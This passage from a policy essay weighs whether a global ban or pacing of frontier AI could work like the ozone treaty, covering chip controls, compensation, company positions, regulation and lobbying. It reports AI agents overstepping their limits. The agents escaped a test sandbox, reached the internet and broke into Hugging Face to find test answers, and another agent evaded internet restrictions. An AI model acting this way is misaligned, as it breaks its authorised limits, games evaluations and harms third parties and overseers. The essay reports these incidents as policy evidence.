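These controls are meant to preserve an American lead, so they differ from a treaty's trade measures. A chip rule modelled on Article 4 would let any country buy chips if it accepted the limit on frontier development and allowed inspections. American companies would have to accept the same limit, or other states would see the rule as protection for American business. Trump has instead suggested selling China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. China would then get the chips by waiting, without agreeing to any restraint.

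The United States can't put this pressure on itself. Taiwan might in theory put it on the United States, because TSMC makes the most advanced chips, but Taiwan depends on American protection against China.

The United States may also lose the leverage that chip exports give it over China if Chinese chips catch up, as it lost the leverage that fishing grounds gave it over Japan once Japan had almost no American fishing allowance left to lose. Bessent says that China has ordered few H200s because it is trying to build its own chips. He thinks China is probably many years behind, but as an official who defends export controls, he has reason to say so.

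### Paying states to hold back

The Multilateral Fund helped bring China and India into the ozone treaty by paying to convert their factories. Under an AI prohibition, the cheapest states to compensate would be those with no AI developers, which would mostly lose access to better tools. Members could offer them free use of existing models, computing power for their universities, or help with medical research.

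China already makes offers of this kind. Xi has promised to help developing countries strengthen their AI capabilities, and at a 2026 summit in New Delhi he proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, Russia, India and China. The Daily Jagran describes the aim as giving developing countries an alternative to expensive Western systems. For this help to count as treaty compensation, China would have to make it conditional on recipients promising not to train frontier models. It has little reason to do so while it competes with the United States for influence.

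Payments would do the most good in countries that could plausibly host a frontier developer if the United States and China restricted theirs. A fund that paid every country without a developer would spend most of its money on countries that were giving up nothing. But if it paid only the likely hosts, other governments might announce AI programmes to qualify.

Compensating the leading developers would cost far more. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's value at the offer price at about $1.5 trillion, including unissued shares, and the shares later traded higher. OpenAI's latest funding round valued it at $1.25 trillion. Paying a tenth of the combined $2.75 trillion would take 55 times the $5 billion that governments had paid into the Multilateral Fund by late 2023, and it would leave out Nvidia, the cloud companies and everyone in China. Developers would lose less than their full valuation because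 they could keep selling existing models. Governments could also reduce the loss by releasing developers from some computing contracts, but that part of the loss would then fall on the cloud companies.

No foreign government has an obvious reason to pay sums like these to American shareholders. The American government might pay them if it wanted to limit AI and needed to overcome opposition from its own industry. Money would also do little to reassure a government that expects AI to decide a future war. Such a government will ask for proof that its rival has stopped.

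### Using other trade as a threat

The American threat to Japan's fishing industry worked because the fishing at stake was worth far more to Japan than whaling. With AI, the two states that most need persuading are the United States and China, the world's largest economies, and what they would give up is worth more than most of what other states could threaten to take away.

The United States and China could threaten each other over trade, but in 2026 they were moving towards less trade conflict, with a truce on tariffs until January 2027 and plans to cut duties on about $30 billion of goods from each side. Each side's share of those goods is worth less than Anthropic's revenue for half a year at its third-quarter rate. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the United States doesn't want to separate the two economies, and neither government has offered to cut tariffs in exchange for a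 limit on AI.

If the United States and China wanted the same thing, they could put strong pressure on other countries. Together they have the leading developers, enormous markets and, through American export rules, much of the control over who gets advanced chips. A country that allowed a banned project could lose access to all three. Other governments would have little such leverage over the United States or China, so the order in which states joined would matter more for AI than it did for CFCs. The Montreal Protocol could start without China and India and add them several years later. An AI treaty that started without the United States and China would have few developers to restrict and few chips to withhold.

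## Would any AI developer gain from a ban?

DuPont supported limits on CFCs when it expected strict rules at home, had a substitute to sell and could expect its competitors to face the same limits. In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development, and some companies delayed their own work. None of these companies appears to have supported a binding ban on building more capable AI. Anthropic has come closest by proposing a legal limit on how quickly developers may use new models to build their successors.

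### From an open letter to a legal speed limit

In July 2026, employees of frontier developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which soon had more than 1,100 signatures. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing that research. The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the employees were asking for the ability to slow down later, not for a slowdown now.

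The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the idea as companies, while Meta declined to comment, according to Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote the same day that preaching doom and centralising control were more dangerous. Signing did not commit anyone to a policy. One signatory at Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred having a plan to panicking, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

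*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues that companies must improve their models more slowly. It proposes that each company give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with China.

The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Three days later, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied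 that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model (ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for an American law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists them:

- risk assessments before a company trains or internally uses an advanced model
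- independent tests, with government power to block unsafe models
- evaluators embedded in each company
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one
- safety thresholds that a company must meet before it advances further

Most of the companies' statements concern support for a slower pace or for audits, which is easy to confuse with support for a ban.

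| Company | Slower pace for everyone | Outside checks | Ban on more capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, by law | Yes, with power to block models | Opposed |
| OpenAI | Yes, in general terms | Promised embedded evaluators | No public support |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, in general terms | Its head proposed an international standards body | No public support |
| xAI | Musk agreed, but doubted that research would slow | Musk endorsed the standards body | No public support |
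| Meta | No | Signed a voluntary accord | No public support |

Government power to block a model would work much like a licence, since a company could still build any system that passed the tests. By contrast, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until Congress passed comprehensive rules. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great and that companies can build it safely.

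The waiting period is a partial exception. Amodei wants the law to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement. That would be a binding prohibition on one method of development, though it would cost companies little today because no model can yet do this. Andrew Yoon of the safety group CivAI told TechCrunch that the proposal would still let companies get dangerously close to that point. DuPont's first offer, a cap on CFCs, also fell well short of what American officials thought necessary.

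### What have the companies given up?

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

By November Anthropic was delaying some of its work anyway. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and stopped general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)). It also barred each new frontier model from capability research on future models for 14 days. Since mid-October, six researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, have had access similar to that of employees (Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo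 dei modelli e chiede una legge*). thezvi complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given its evaluators the full access it promised.

OpenAI has also interrupted its work. In August it announced a two-week pause in some training (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, 2026). In September it paused training and most other work with its most capable models after an agent got round its internet restrictions, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests (Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

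Pauses like OpenAI's are weak evidence of support for an industry-wide limit, because any manufacturer might hold back a faulty product. Anthropic's training delay is somewhat stronger evidence, since Amodei says no incident prompted it. But *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that both companies kept releasing frontier models during the autumn, and Anthropic had released two in November before it stopped.

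Competitors didn't wait, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors seem to have been less worried about the cost of the delay. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading after the announcement, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, though one morning's trading in a newly listed share is weak evidence.

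### When a limit would raise profits

A developer could gain from a limit even without a new product to sell, if the limit ended an expensive race. Suppose two companies each sell $60 billion of AI services a year, and each can spend $30 billion on training a better model. If only one of them does so, it takes $35 billion of sales from the other. Ignoring other costs, the first company would earn these amounts, in billions of dollars:

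| | Rival trains a new model | Rival doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Company trains a new model | 30 | 65 |
| Company doesn't | 25 | 60 |

Each company earns more by training, whatever its rival does. Both therefore train, and each earns $30 billion. A rule that stopped both from training would double their profits.

The result changes if better models also attract new customers. If the new models bring each company another $40 billion of sales, each earns $70 billion when both train, and a ban would cost it $10 billion. This version is probably more realistic, because AI companies' sales are growing quickly and their owners and suppliers are counting on more growth. A company in this position might support a delay but not a ban, since a delay only postpones the new sales.

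DuPont needed limits on CFCs to sell its substitutes, but AI developers don't need limits on AI to sell their existing models. Safer designs that might need such limits to sell, such as Bengio's Scientist AI, mostly belong to others or are unfinished.

The example also assumes that the rule binds every serious competitor. Amodei's proposed law would bind American developers, and he would rely on export controls to keep China behind. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his September proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. DuPont had wanted assurances that a treaty would not give European producers an advantage, and American developers have no comparable assurance about their Chinese competitors.

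### How serious is the threat of rules at home?

American developers have good reason to expect more rules on audits and disclosure. California already has a law on frontier AI, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In June, two members of Congress proposed to freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of four leading developers. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026).

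The November elections increased the pressure. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports an exit poll in which two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. The state legislators who wrote California's and Colorado's AI laws won seats in the House, which Democrats will control from January. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Senator Ed Markey promised technology executives a flood of subpoenas.

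A federal ban is much less likely. President Trump has dismissed people who want to slow AI as "negative forces", and he can veto any bill. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate. His main response so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the leading American developers signed in September. They promised internal controls and outside auditors, but Truthout's *The Tech Oligarchs Have Captured Washington* notes that the accord has no explicit legal liability or means of enforcement.

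European rules add little pressure for a ban. The EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Neither those requirements nor the state laws limit how capable AI systems can be.

The American government can already stop a model without a new law. In June it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. A developer might therefore want a federal law partly to limit what officials can do.

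### Was Hugging Face AI's ozone hole?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had made them less likely to refuse. According to OpenAI's account in The Decoder, the models escaped the test environment through a previously unknown flaw, reached the internet, and identified Hugging Face as a possible source of the test answers.

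The attack affected the industry within days. *Pacing the Frontier* appeared the following week, and Altman said the attack raised long-term questions about how companies should handle the new rate of progress. Amodei later gave two main reasons for slowing down, the attack and the fact that AI had begun to speed up its own development. But the demand for rules predated the attack. Amodei had argued in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that governments should be able to intervene against dangerous models.

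The attack, like the ozone hole, was a predicted harm that then occurred. But the hole returned every spring, and only a worldwide cut in CFCs could shrink it. A single company can respond to an escaped agent by building a better test environment, and OpenAI's rivals can tell themselves that their own is good enough. The attack also caused no deaths and far less damage than the billions of dollars that politicians tend to specify in AI bills.

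The ozone hole prompted governments to act, but the Hugging Face attack has so far had more effect on companies, and perhaps on voters, than on the American government, although Washington and Beijing have promised a channel for reporting AI incidents. Voters were also angry about data centres and jobs, so the exit polls can't show how much the attack mattered. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol about two years after the hole was discovered, and only five months have passed since the attack.

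### Money on both sides

Two networks of political groups fought over AI regulation in the 2026 elections. Public First, which wants stricter rules, says it spent more than $63 million. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules, spent at least $54 million. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen.

Their largest fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and was running for Congress. Sledge (2026) calculates in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks spent $21.3 million on his primary, out of $50.7 million on all primaries. Bores lost, as Leading the Future had wanted, but OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million to the group.

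The companies' own money also went to different sides. Anthropic (2026) has given $40 million to Public First Action, the network's non-profit arm, on condition that none of it goes towards elections. Amodei separately gave $1 million to the network. Meta pledged $65 million to its own political groups and later took back $25 million, according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026). OpenAI endorsed a slower pace while Brockman, its president, was helping to pay for a campaign against the politicians most likely to require one. His donations were personal, but an outsider can't easily tell whether they or the endorsement better reflect what the company wants.

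Anthropic's lobbying has also differed from its public position. In June Anthropic wrote that states should keep full authority over AI unless Congress passed a strong law. In October a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress leaked. It would have let the government block a model only with a judge's approval, and only if the model posed an imminent danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing over $1 billion in damage. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the bill would also have stopped any other federal agency from halting a model and overridden state rules on audits, risk disclosures and incident reports. Six weeks after the leak, Amodei argued that federal law should mostly be a minimum that states could exceed.

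thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, accuses the company of putting its business before safety. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was milder at first. He called the bill "pretty reasonable" and noted that even someone who took safety seriously might not trust this president with emergency powers. The suspension in June gives that explanation some weight. By the end of November Bullock had hardened, because this was still the only federal bill Anthropic had supported.

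### A leader's advantage or a race nobody can leave?

Critics see the companies' proposals as a way to burden competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that regulation designed for firms with many lawyers lets the leading companies write the rules and keep out new competitors. A $50 million audit would cost 0.1% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales and half of revenue for one with $100 million.

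The signatories describe a race. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* quotes Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". If this account is right, Anthropic was consistent when it dropped its pledge in February and called for a law in November, because the company will slow down for long only if others must do the same.

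Both explanations can be true of the same company, as they were of DuPont. The kind of rule a company supports is some evidence of which matters more. Audits and paperwork are hardest on small firms, while limits on the most capable models mainly affect the leaders. Amodei's waiting period would apply to models that advance the frontier, giving slower rivals time to catch up, which supports the race explanation. The October bill supports the critics' explanation, although its restrictions on government power would have helped every frontier developer, not just Anthropic.

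A company's rank matters too. Some critics say AI companies support limits to protect their lead, while others quoted by Huxiu suspect that the companies have fallen behind and want to change the rules. Critics can allege self-interest whether a company is ahead or behind, so its current rank can't show whether they are right. A company's support would be more believable if it kept backing the same limit after gaining or losing the lead.

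The best evidence would be what companies ask for in private. Outsiders learned of Philip Morris's private campaign against a strong tobacco treaty only when lawsuits exposed its documents. DuPont publicly supported an international limit on CFCs a year before governments agreed on one. Bullock suggests testing Anthropic in a similar way, by writing the strong bill that Amodei's essay describes and asking whether the company supports it. Amodei has promised to make such a law one of his top priorities, and the new Congress meets in January.
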